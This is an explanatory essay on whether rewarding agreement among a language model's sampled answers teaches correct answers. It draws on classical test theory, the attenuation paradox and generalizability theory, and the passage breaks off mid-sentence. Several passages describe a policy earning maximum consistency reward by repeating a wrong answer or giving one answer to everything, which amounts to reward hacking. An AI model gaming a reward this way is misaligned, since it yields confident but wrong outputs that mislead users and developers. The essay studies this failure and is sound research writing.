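# Self-consistency as a training reward: does rewarding agreement teach correct answers?

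## How agreement among a model's answers became a reward

Much of the recent progress of large language models in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual scoring rule compares the model's final answer with a gold label, a reference answer known to be right. This gold reward is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Some methods use no gold labels. They draw many answers to the same question from the model and reward it when the answers agree. A reward computed from agreement among a model's own outputs is called a consistency reward.

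Researchers try rewarding agreement because gold labels are scarce, whereas measuring agreement takes only computing time. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, point out that experts have to write the solutions to mathematics problems and that someone has to build the tests for checking programs. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, name clinical diagnostics and aerospace engineering as fields where labelling takes a great deal of specialist time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect reliable reference answers to become harder to get once models match or pass human experts.

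In psychometrics, the science of testing, a measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures the right thing. A consistency reward trains a model directly for reliability. The question is when this also improves validity, and when it only makes a wrong answer more repeatable.

### Sampling and voting

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before choosing each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same question yields the same text each time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the text can differ between runs. A setting called the temperature controls how much it differs, with higher values spreading the choice more evenly across tokens. A model used in this way is a policy, a probability distribution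 over outputs, and training changes that distribution.

To compare samples, a program must extract a final answer from each one. Many prompts ask the model to put its answer in a marked box, and the program reads the answer in the first box. Small decisions then affect what counts as agreement. The evaluation in *RoiRL* (2025) uses an algebra library so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer, and breaks ties at random. Fang and colleagues break ties in favour of the shortest answer. The majority vote is the most frequent answer, even if it appears in less than half of the samples, though Zhao and colleagues note that this is strictly a plurality.

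Voting over samples began as a way to get better answers from a trained model without further training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its steps before answering. They drew 40 samples per question and returned the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning. With Google's PaLM-540B model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They called the method self-consistency, a term that now also refers to how often a model's repeated samples on the same question give the same final answer.

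Wang and colleagues hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several valid ways to reach its one right answer, while faulty reasoning can go wrong in many places and is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice. They also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability the model gave to the whole text, but this did not improve accuracy (74.1%). The model gave its solutions similar probabilities, so the useful information was in how many of them reached each answer.

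As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound that holds whether or not that answer is correct. If there are m possible answers and the most probable one leads every other by at least γ in probability, a vote over K samples returns it with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)·e^(−Kγ²/2). For example, if three possible answers have probabilities 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, the margin is 3/8, and a vote over 64 samples returns the most probable one at least 97.8% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance that the vote returns the right one falls to zero as the number of samples grows.

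Pass@k measures what a model can produce, as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among k samples. Maj@k measures what a vote returns, as the share of questions on which the majority vote of k samples is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the standard way to estimate pass@k. The method is to draw at least k samples for each question, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k of them picked without replacement would all be wrong. The estimate for that question is one minus that chance. If two of eight samples for a question are correct and five share one wrong answer, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 79%, pass@8 is 100% and maj@8 is zero.

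With recent models, the majority vote still misses some questions that at least one sample answers correctly. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) drew 16 samples per question from three open reasoning models on 150 competition-mathematics questions. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time.

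### Training a policy with a reward

Several of the methods described below use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO replaces that second model with the average reward of a group of samples. One round on one question goes like this:

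1. Sample a group of outputs from the current policy (*DeepSeekMath* used 64).
2. Score each output, which gives rewards r₁, r₂, and so on.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Update the model's parameters so that every token in an output with a positive advantage becomes more probable in its context, and every token in an output with a negative advantage less probable.

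The next round samples from the updated policy. Two mechanisms keep the changes small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount in a single update, and a penalty grows as the policy moves further from a reference copy of the model.

An output's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If all outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the outputs are all correct or all wrong. Partly for this reason, Fang and colleagues filter out questions with very high or very low agreement.

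### Eight answers under two rewards

*Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its method with a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses, and tips 20% of the total. The right answer is $108. One of the model's sampled answers is $96 because it leaves out the appetizer.

Suppose, with invented counts, that a policy produces eight answers to this question: five of the correct $108, two of $96, and one of $90, which leaves out the tip. The gold reward gives 1 to the five correct samples and 0 to the rest. The majority-vote reward, the most common consistency reward, gives 1 to samples that match the majority answer and 0 to the rest, so it rewards the same five. Under both, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Now suppose the counts for $108 and $96 are swapped, so that five samples leave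 out the appetizer and two are correct.

| Group | Answer | Samples | Advantage under gold reward | Advantage under majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right majority | $108 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | $96 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | $90 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Wrong majority | $96 | 5 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| | $108 (correct) | 2 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| | $90 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

The majority-vote column holds the same numbers in both groups because the calculation uses only the counts. When the majority is right, the model gets exactly the training it would have got from a gold label, without needing one. If the majority is wrong, the update makes the two correct samples less likely and the five wrong ones more likely. The next vote is then more likely to return $96. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong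 answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows over the rounds.

In 57% of the wrong majority votes that Ma and Zhang counted, none of the sixteen samples had the right answer. A gold reward would score every sample zero in these cases and teach the model nothing, so the majority-vote reward has no useful signal to reverse. It would still train the model towards its most common mistake, unless all the samples already gave the same answer.

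### From decoding to training

In 2022, Huang and colleagues used majority voting to select training data. They sampled 32 solutions per question from PaLM-540B and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the majority answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured by majority vote both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. They acknowledged that the selected answer is "not necessarily a correct answer", but relied on a pattern in the GSM8K training questions. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer solutions supporting them, so they added fewer incorrect solutions to the training set.

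Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model to imitate majority answers but not directly against minority ones. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did both in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. From eight samples, they took one with the most frequent answer as the winner and one with the least frequent as the loser, then trained the model to make the winner more probable relative to the loser. They skipped questions on which the leading answer had less than half the votes. They weighted each pair by the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, so in the right-majority group above, a pair with $108 as the winner and $90 as the loser would have a weight of (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. After one round of training, the model's answers agreed more often, and for the second round they raised the minimum vote share on GSM8K to 70%.

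In both methods the labels stay fixed while the model trains on them. In 2025 several groups moved the vote into reinforcement learning, taking a new vote from the current policy at each step. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained on a benchmark's questions without its answers, drawing 64 samples for the vote and using 32 of them for the GRPO update. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used one set of 32 samples for both the vote and the update. Reinforcement learning draws about that many anyway, so the vote needed no extra samples. Fang and colleagues also had the model write new questions, starting from 500 seed problems. All three groups reported gains on mathematics benchmarks close to those from training with gold labels, at least for a while.

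Because the model votes again at every step, the label changes as the policy changes. This can help, because a better policy produces better votes, and Zuo and colleagues credit this effect for trained models that surpass the maj@k of the model they started from. But nothing outside the model constrains the label. Shafayat and colleagues observe that the objective encourages consistency "independently of correctness", and that a policy giving the same response to every question would earn the maximum reward.

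### The family of rewards

The majority vote needs short answers that a program can match. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relaxes this requirement by grouping answers that mean the same thing, which extends the idea to free-form questions. Each answer's reward is the fraction of the group's samples that fall in its cluster. In the right-majority group above, the rewards become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 instead of 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO penalizes the single $90 sample more than each of the two $96 samples. The method also excludes questions on which the samples vary widely or almost all agree.

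Other rewards don't compare answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Zhao and colleagues reward self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely. In the table, p is the next-token distribution, U is the uniform distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

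| Reward | What one output earns | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its answer is the most frequent in the group, otherwise 0 | Zuo and colleagues |
| Semantic clusters | Size of its meaning cluster ÷ size of the group | Zhang and colleagues |
| Entropy | Average over its tokens of Σ p log p (entropy with a minus sign) | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
| Self-certainty | Average over its tokens of KL(U ‖ p) | Zhao and colleagues |

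The entropy reward has a maximum of zero, which it reaches when one token has all the probability. Self-certainty has no maximum and keeps rising as the least likely tokens lose their remaining probability. Both measure confidence within one output rather than agreement among several, but they belong with agreement rewards because a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one token at every step will write nearly the same text every time. Prabhudesai and colleagues concede at the outset that "confidence is not a guarantee of correctness".

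Whether any of these rewards teaches correct answers depends on how often a model's mistakes lead to the same wrong answer. Prasad and colleagues explicitly make the optimistic assumption that mistakes are "often random", so wrong solutions rarely agree. But five samples could each independently make an easy mistake, such as leaving out the appetizer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex tasks the majority can reflect "a systematic but incorrect bias". According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal framework for determining when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

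## What test theory means by reliability and validity

Psychologists have spent a century studying what they can learn from repeated measurement about things they cannot observe directly, such as ability or mood. Their oldest framework, classical test theory, starts from the fact that a person who takes the same test twice rarely gets exactly the same score.

### The true score

Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, a paper on reliability statistics, set out the model. An observed score X has two parts, a true score T and an error E:

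X = T + E

A person's true score is the average score they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test. The error is the difference between one observed score and that average, so it averages zero over repetitions and does not correlate with the true score.

The name "true score" is misleading. Some early theorists thought of it as a fixed fact about the person, which a test estimates well or badly. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook instead defined it as one person's average score over repetitions of a particular test under particular conditions. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* describes this as "a conveniently chosen mathematical definition". The definition does not require the average to be correct.

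If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy, the readings for someone who weighs 70 kg scatter around 72, so the true score is 72. The extra two kilograms are a systematic error because they recur in every reading. E includes only random error, which here is the scatter around 72. *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* likewise notes that the formula's error term covers unsystematic influences by definition.

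Reliability is a property of scores in a group. Because true scores and errors don't correlate, the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true-score share:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

If true scores on the bathroom scale have a variance of 96 across a group of people and the scatter adds 4, the reliability is 96/100, or 0.96. Reliability is also the expected correlation between two parallel tests, which give each person the same true score and have equal variances. The two extra kilograms don't affect reliability, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the variance.

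A systematic error that differs between people affects reliability and can raise it. If a history test uses difficult language, poor readers lose marks each time they take it, so differences in reading ability become part of the differences in true scores. In the 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance and describes it as "excess reliable variance".

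Sijtsma and Pfadt give the extreme example, which they admit is nonsensical, of adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence score and blood sugar level. The total would hardly change if the measurements were repeated, so its reliability would be close to 1, even though it measures nothing useful. Classical test theory allows such a total. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, defend the theory as a general theory of noise that does not require the parts of a test to measure the same attribute.

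### A ceiling without a floor

In 1904 Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens correlations. Suppose a researcher wants to compare a test with a criterion, an outside measure of whatever the test is for. The test score is X = T + E, and the criterion score is Y = U + F, where U is the criterion's true score and F its random error. If the errors correlate with nothing else, they drop out of the covariance between X and Y, which then equals the covariance between T and U. They stay in the two variances, however, and so make the denominator of the correlation larger:

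corr(X, Y) = cov(T, U) / (σ_X · σ_Y) = corr(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Dividing both sides by the square root gives Spearman's correction for attenuation, which estimates what the correlation would be without random error. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* applies the correction to noisy measurements of gene activity and protein levels in yeast.

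In this formula, the correlation between test and criterion is at most the square root of the test's reliability, because neither corr(T, U) nor the criterion's reliability can exceed 1. A test with a reliability of 0.81 can therefore correlate at most 0.90 with a criterion. If the criterion also has a reliability of 0.81, the limit falls to 0.81. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, expect real correlations to be much lower than this limit.

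Reliability sets no corresponding lower limit on validity. In the formula, the reliabilities only multiply corr(T, U), which can be zero or negative however high the reliabilities are, so a perfectly reliable test can be unrelated to the criterion. Textbooks therefore call reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The correction can be very inaccurate in practice. In a simulation with realistic values, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* set the true correlation at 0.80 and got corrected estimates between 0.38 and an impossible 1.72. The derivation also assumes that errors in the test and the criterion are uncorrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can inflate a correlation instead of weakening it. Using a majority vote as the label clearly violates the assumption of uncorrelated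 errors, because the votes come from the same model that makes the mistakes.

### The attenuation paradox

Although the ceiling on validity rises with reliability, making a test more reliable can make it less valid. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) recounts how Harold Gulliksen noticed this in 1945. Gulliksen's rules for a highly reliable test were that the items should correlate strongly and that about half of the test takers should pass each one. Taken to the extreme, these rules produce a test on which half of the people score zero and the other half get everything right. Ledyard Tucker explained why a year later. If items of equal difficulty correlate perfectly, anyone who passes one passes all of them, so the whole test sorts people into two groups, as a single item would. Jane Loevinger named the problem the attenuation paradox in 1954.

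The effect can be calculated for a test of ten items, each passed by half of a group whose abilities are normally distributed. If any two items correlate at 0.44, the test has a reliability of 0.89 and its total score correlates with ability at 0.90. If the items correlate perfectly, the reliability rises to 1.00 but the correlation with ability falls to 0.80. Both correlations with ability are below their ceilings (0.94 and 1.00 respectively), but the more reliable test is much further below its ceiling.

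Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here because the relation between ability and score is curved. With a coefficient that allows for the curve, the paradox still occurs, but under a narrower range of conditions. Lord also thought that people had a "greatly magnified notion" of how often it occurs in actual achievement and aptitude tests. Others accepted the mathematics but did not change their approach. According to Engelhard (*Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*), Tucker still considered it safer for item reliabilities to be too high than too low, and Gulliksen's own 1950 textbook left the paradox out.

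A related problem occurs in practice when test makers choose items because they agree with one another. Smits and colleagues had 242 patients' answers to ten items of a depression questionnaire, and a diagnosis of each patient from a clinical interview. They built two five-item versions. One maximized Cronbach's alpha, the most popular estimate of reliability, which rises when items correlate with each other. The other maximized the correlation with the diagnosis.

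| Items chosen to maximize | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among items | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with the diagnosis | 0.63 | 0.40 |

The two versions had only one item in common. Smits and colleagues explain that items that agree strongly tend to carry the same information about the diagnosis, while more varied items add to each other. They also point out that alpha is a lower bound on reliability, and a poor one when items correlate weakly, so the version with the lower alpha may not be less reliable. Their result therefore shows the harm in optimizing a measure of agreement instead of the outcome one cares about, but it doesn't clearly show that reliability reduces validity. In *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) similarly warn test makers that choosing items for consistency narrows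 what a test covers.

### What makes a score valid

So far validity has meant correlation with a criterion. This works for a questionnaire that is supposed to predict a diagnosis, but intelligence and anxiety have no criterion that everyone accepts. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an alternative called construct validity. The researcher states a theory of the attribute as a network of laws connecting it to other attributes and to observable behaviour, then tests whether the scores behave as the theory predicts. An anxiety score, for instance, should rise before an exam and correlate only weakly with vocabulary.

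Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, says this often goes wrong because researchers collect whatever correlations are easy to get and look for a meaning afterwards. They also never settle the question, since the network has no natural boundary.

Messick broadened construct validity to include the other kinds of validity. He treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Correlation with a criterion is one of several kinds of evidence for validity, and the consequences of using the scores are another. Besides construct-irrelevant variance, Messick lists a second threat to validity, which is that a test may leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure.

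Michael Kane's argument-based approach, from 1992, turns this into a procedure. The researcher writes down the steps that lead from the score to the conclusion and then looks for evidence for each, especially the doubtful ones. A modest conclusion needs fewer steps and so less evidence. Kane later distinguished theoretical constructs from what he called observable attributes, such as skill at simple arithmetic items. A researcher can define an observable attribute by a range of tasks, without a theory of how the mind works.

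Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected much of this in 2004. For them, a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations cannot establish that, so validation has to study how people arrive at their answers. One of their examples is a test in which children predict which way a balance will tip. A theory of cognitive development describes the rules children use at each stage, and researchers can check whether the pattern of answers fits those rules. Sijtsma thinks putting theory first is a good idea but doubts it can work for every attribute. Few attributes have such a detailed theory, and for creativity, leadership or empathy the wider network of correlations may be the only evidence available.

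The criterion account is enough to decide whether a language model's answer to a mathematics question is right. Lin (2027) makes a similar distinction in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research with language models. A model used as a tool mainly needs testing for accuracy against a criterion, robustness to changes in the prompt and well-calibrated probabilities. Claims about the model itself, such as that it is anxious or has moral preferences, need evidence of construct validity.

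Accuracy here has to mean the share of answers that match the gold label, because answers can correlate perfectly with the gold labels and still all be wrong. For example, if a model adds up restaurant bills and always leaves out the 20% tip, every total is wrong but correlates perfectly with the correct one.

Open-ended questions have no gold label to match, so only the construct and argument-based accounts of validity can apply to them. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies one of these accounts to questions of value, using tests from economists who ask people how much they would pay for something. Economic theory constrains how the answers should relate to one another, though it does not specify the right amount. The newest models passed every theoretical test that the study could score, but the values they gave still differed from model to model. The study concludes that coherent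 answers are necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model's judgement.

A gold label cannot show that a test is valid in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, because a model can reach the right answer through a feature of the question unrelated to the reasoning it is supposed to do. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared how consistently six models answered clinical questions with a score for faithfulness, which is how well a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer. The two correlated negatively (−0.47 over 900 cases), and the study suggests that a model which keeps repeating an answer may have "a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning". This distinction doesn't matter for judging whether an agreed answer is correct, but it does matter for concluding from a rise in accuracy that the model has learned to reason better.

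### Applying the theory to models

The obvious way to apply classical test theory to a consistency reward is to treat each question as a person, each sample as a repetition of the test, the final answer as the score, and the gold label as the criterion. Variation between samples is then random error, and a mistake the model makes every time is part of the true score.

The theory fits language models better than people in one respect. Smits and colleagues note that nobody can repeat a test on a person under identical conditions, partly because people remember their earlier answers. But a researcher can draw as many independent samples from a language model as the budget allows, and so can actually carry out the thought experiment used to define the true score.

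The fit is worse for the average. In the right-majority version of the restaurant bill, the eight answers (five of $108, two of $96 and one of $90) have a mean of $102.75, which no sample gave. The majority vote ignores how far apart the answers are, and answers that are names or formulas have no mean. Researchers therefore usually measure agreement directly. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) defines self-consistency as the share of pairs of samples that agree, and notes that this equals the observed-agreement term in Joseph Fleiss's statistic for multiple raters. In the example, 11 of the 28 pairs agree, or 39%.

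Raw agreement of this kind is not a reliability coefficient, although people often use the two terms interchangeably, a problem that *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* notes in medical research. Agreement is the degree to which repeated scores are identical, while reliability is how well the scores tell one object from another, which depends on how different the objects are. The bathroom scale had a reliability of 0.96 in a mixed group. Among boxers in a single weight class, whose true scores have a variance of only 4, the same scale with the same scatter would have a reliability of 0.50. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* makes this point about patients. *The reliability paradox* discusses its consequences in cognitive psychology, where tasks that produce a robust effect often fail to measure differences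 between people reliably.

A consistency reward increases when a model's sampled answers to the same question agree, and it doesn't require answers to differ between questions. The table shows four hypothetical models that answer a large set of restaurant-bill questions. Each model gives the same answer every time it is asked a given question, so all four earn the full majority-vote reward.

| What the model always does | Agreement | Reliability across questions | Correlation with gold labels | Correct answers |
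|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the bill correctly | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Leaves out the 20% tip | 100% | 1 | 1 | None |
| Counts the letters in the question | 100% | 1 | About 0 | Almost none |
| Answers "7" | 100% | Undefined | Undefined | Only where the bill is $7 |

The model that answers "7" to everything has no variance in its true scores or its errors, so its reliability is zero divided by zero. Fleiss's statistic is also zero divided by zero, because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance, which is perfect when the model gives only one answer. Training on a reliability coefficient would therefore not reward this extreme form of collapse. It would still fully reward forgetting the tip or counting letters, since both habits produce stable differences between questions.

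AI researchers often call agreement "reliability", which is harmless for many purposes. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) measures reliability as the share of answers that stay the same when the wording or the order of options changes, and tests validity separately. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) does the same with eye charts on which every symbol points the same way. Google's Gemini, in its fast mode, gave all the symbols on a chart the same label in 96% of trials but was only 43% accurate. According to the study, checking consistency alone would have passed the least accurate setup tested.

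The comparison with testing is weakest for training. Averaging more repetitions of a test reduces random error without changing the true score, but a consistency reward changes the model and therefore its true score. If we treat the counts in the restaurant example as the policy's probabilities, the average answer with a wrong majority is $98.25, a systematic error of $9.75 below the correct $108. If training then moves all the probability to $96, the random error disappears but the systematic error grows to $12. With a right majority, training with the same reward can move the average from $102.75 to $108, which removes the systematic error.

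Tucker's point about redundant items applies to sampled answers. Once all 64 samples for a question give the same answer, voting over them provides no more information about the right answer than a single sample does.

### What a reliability coefficient says about an AI judge

Researchers also use language models as judges that score other models' answers, and some have borrowed reliability coefficients from test theory to show that a judge is good. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what such a coefficient measures. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether short answers to science questions contained each element on ten-element checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. The analysis covers the 180 of 210 answers for which the judge's output was usable.

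The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting an element that was missing. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no scores, which needs no gold labels. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels. Since a judge that made no mistakes would get almost the same value, 0.52 can't be read as the judge's reliability.

The coefficient mostly reflected how much the answers differed in quality. In simulations that held the error rate at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by making the answers more varied. A judge with a 20% error rate scored slightly higher on a varied set (0.457) than one with a 10% error rate on a more uniform set (0.451). Repeated mistakes also raised the real judge's KR-20, which would have averaged 0.470 if its errors had occurred at the same rates but independently of each other. Its errors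 tended to fall on the same answers, where they have the same effect on KR-20 as real differences in quality.

The paper acknowledges that the near-identical values are partly luck, since Zhu used one judge and questions that formed only 13 usable groups. The argument does not depend on those values, because KR-20 compares answers and checklist elements, and with one judge working from one prompt there is no variation between judges for it to measure. Yet Zhu found a published evaluation that treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the ability to judge.

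Zhu recommends testing the judge either by comparing its verdicts with gold labels or by changing the conditions under which it works, such as the wording of its instructions. Generalizability theory, which extends classical test theory, calls such a condition a facet. Sampling the judge repeatedly with the same prompt measures only the randomness of decoding. Rewording the instructions can reveal that a verdict depends on the wording, but measuring how often the verdicts are right still requires gold labels.

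## Generalizability theory: consistent across what?

Classical test theory puts everything that changes between repeated measurements into a single error term, but it doesn't specify what counts as a repetition. To check a model's answer to the restaurant question, a researcher could sample the model again with the same prompt, reword the question, or ask a different model. Suppose the model leaves out the appetizer because of an ambiguous phrase in the question. The mistake will recur in new samples but may disappear when the question is reworded, so it is systematic error under resampling and random error under rewording. The model's answers can therefore be highly reliable across samples but unreliable across rewordings.

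Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam dealt with this problem in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Their generalizability theory splits the error term into parts from different facets, such as the wording of a question, the rater who marks the answer or the day of the test. The object of measurement is whatever the researcher wants to compare, usually people. Its universe score is the average score it would get over all the conditions the researcher wants to generalize to. The universe score replaces the true score of classical theory and, like the true score, isn't necessarily correct.

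The researcher chooses the universe. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* describes two investigators who study writing. One wants to generalize over college instructors with doctorates in English, and the other over high school English teachers. The same essay can have a different universe score for each investigator without either being mistaken.

### Splitting the error

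Brennan works through an invented study by an investigator called Smith. A group of people write essays on the same set of topics, and the same raters score every essay. The design is crossed, which means that every combination of person, topic and rater occurs. Each score is the sum of an overall mean μ and seven effects, for persons (p), topics (t), raters (r) and their combinations:

X_ptr = μ + ν_p + ν_t + ν_r + ν_pt + ν_pr + ν_tr + ν_ptr

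The effect ν_p is how far a person's universe score lies above or below the overall mean. The effect ν_t is a topic's difficulty, and ν_r is a rater's leniency. The combined effect ν_pt is how much better or worse a person does on one topic than their general ability and the topic's difficulty would predict. The last effect, ν_ptr, also contains any noise the other six don't account for. Because the effects are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores is the sum of their seven variances, which are called the variance components.

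Smith first runs a generalizability study, or G-study, to estimate the components. The method is easiest to follow with one facet, such as a test on which everyone answers the same n items. The analysis of variance gives a mean square for persons, MS(p), which measures how much people's averages differ, and a residual mean square, MS(pi), which measures how inconsistently people do from item to item. The expected value of MS(p) is σ²(pi) + n·σ²(p), and that of MS(pi) is σ²(pi). Subtracting one from the other and dividing by n leaves an estimate of the variance between persons:

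σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pi)] / n

With two facets, the same kind of subtraction has more terms. Smith then uses the components in a decision study, or D-study, to predict how well a particular design would work. If each person's score averages several topics and raters, Smith divides each component by the number of topics, raters or both, depending on which facets it involves. The table shows the result for three topics and two raters.

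| Source of variance | One topic, one rater | Average over 3 topics and 2 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Topics | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Person × topic | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Person × rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Topic × rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Person × topic × rater, and noise | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The generalizability coefficient corresponds to the classical reliability coefficient. It is the share of universe-score variance in the total once the researcher has left out everything that affects all persons equally:

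coefficient = universe-score variance / (universe-score variance + relative error variance)

Relative error is error in comparing people. A hard topic or a strict rater lowers everyone's score without changing the ranking, so relative error includes only the components that combine persons with a facet. These add up to 0.09, and the coefficient is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. If Smith needs the scores themselves to be accurate, for example to apply a pass mark, the error also includes the topic and rater components. That raises the error variance to 0.12, called the absolute error variance, and lowers the coefficient to 0.68, called the index of dependability.

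The components also show which extra observations would raise the coefficient most. In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) analyses a California science assessment in which students did five practical tasks, such as testing lake water to find out why fish were dying. Students differed greatly in which tasks they did well on (a component of 0.493, against 0.298 for students' overall level), but the raters ranked the students almost identically. With five tasks and one rater, the coefficient was 0.70. The classical formula predicts that doubling the number of scores would raise it to 0.82, but adding a second rater raised it only to 0.72, because the error from the choice of tasks remained. Ten tasks with one rater reached 0.82, while five tasks with three raters reached only 0.73, despite using 50% more scores.

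Drawing more samples from a language model with one prompt wording has the same limitation. It reduces the error that varies between samples but not the effect of the wording.

### Fixed and random facets

Smith treats topics and raters as random facets, meaning that those in the study are a sample from a larger universe. Brennan's second investigator, Jones, would use the same three topics every time and replace only the raters, which makes topics a fixed facet. A person who does unusually well on those topics will do so in every repetition, so the person × topic component of 0.05 moves from the error to the universe score. The coefficient becomes (0.25 + 0.05)/(0.25 + 0.05 + 0.04), or 0.88.

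Jones uses the same essays and marks as Smith. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 because Jones, unlike Smith, makes no claim about how people would write on other topics.

If an investigator fixes every facet, there is no error left and the coefficient is 1 by definition. Brennan calls this nonsensical, since no real test is that precise. An investigator can easily do this with a language model by using greedy decoding and a single wording.

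Researchers can also fix a facet by accident. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had language models judge the same responses three times to measure how much their scores vary between runs. At first, the service that relayed the requests returned stored copies of earlier replies for 99.8% of the repeats. The judges looked almost perfectly self-consistent until Anand noticed that the replies had the same identifiers.

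### Kane's sampling model

Michael Kane's *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982) uses generalizability theory to define validity. In this model, a measurement procedure samples observations from a universe and uses them to estimate the universe score. Validity is the accuracy of the estimates, and reliability is their consistency with one another. The estimates can be consistent but inaccurate if every sample comes from the same small part of the universe.

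Standardizing a test has this effect. Giving everyone the same writing topic makes the comparison fairer, because topics differ in difficulty. But the topic suits some people better than others, and their advantage now recurs each time they take the test. It no longer shows up as inconsistency, although it is still an error if the goal is to measure how well they write in general.

Kane therefore distinguished two universes. A standardized procedure can draw only on a narrow one, such as essays on the chosen topic, and consistency within it is reliability. Validity concerns the broader universe in which people are interested. Brennan writes this out for one topic and one rater. Both formulas have the same denominator, D = σ²(p) + σ²(pt) + σ²(pr) + σ²(ptr):

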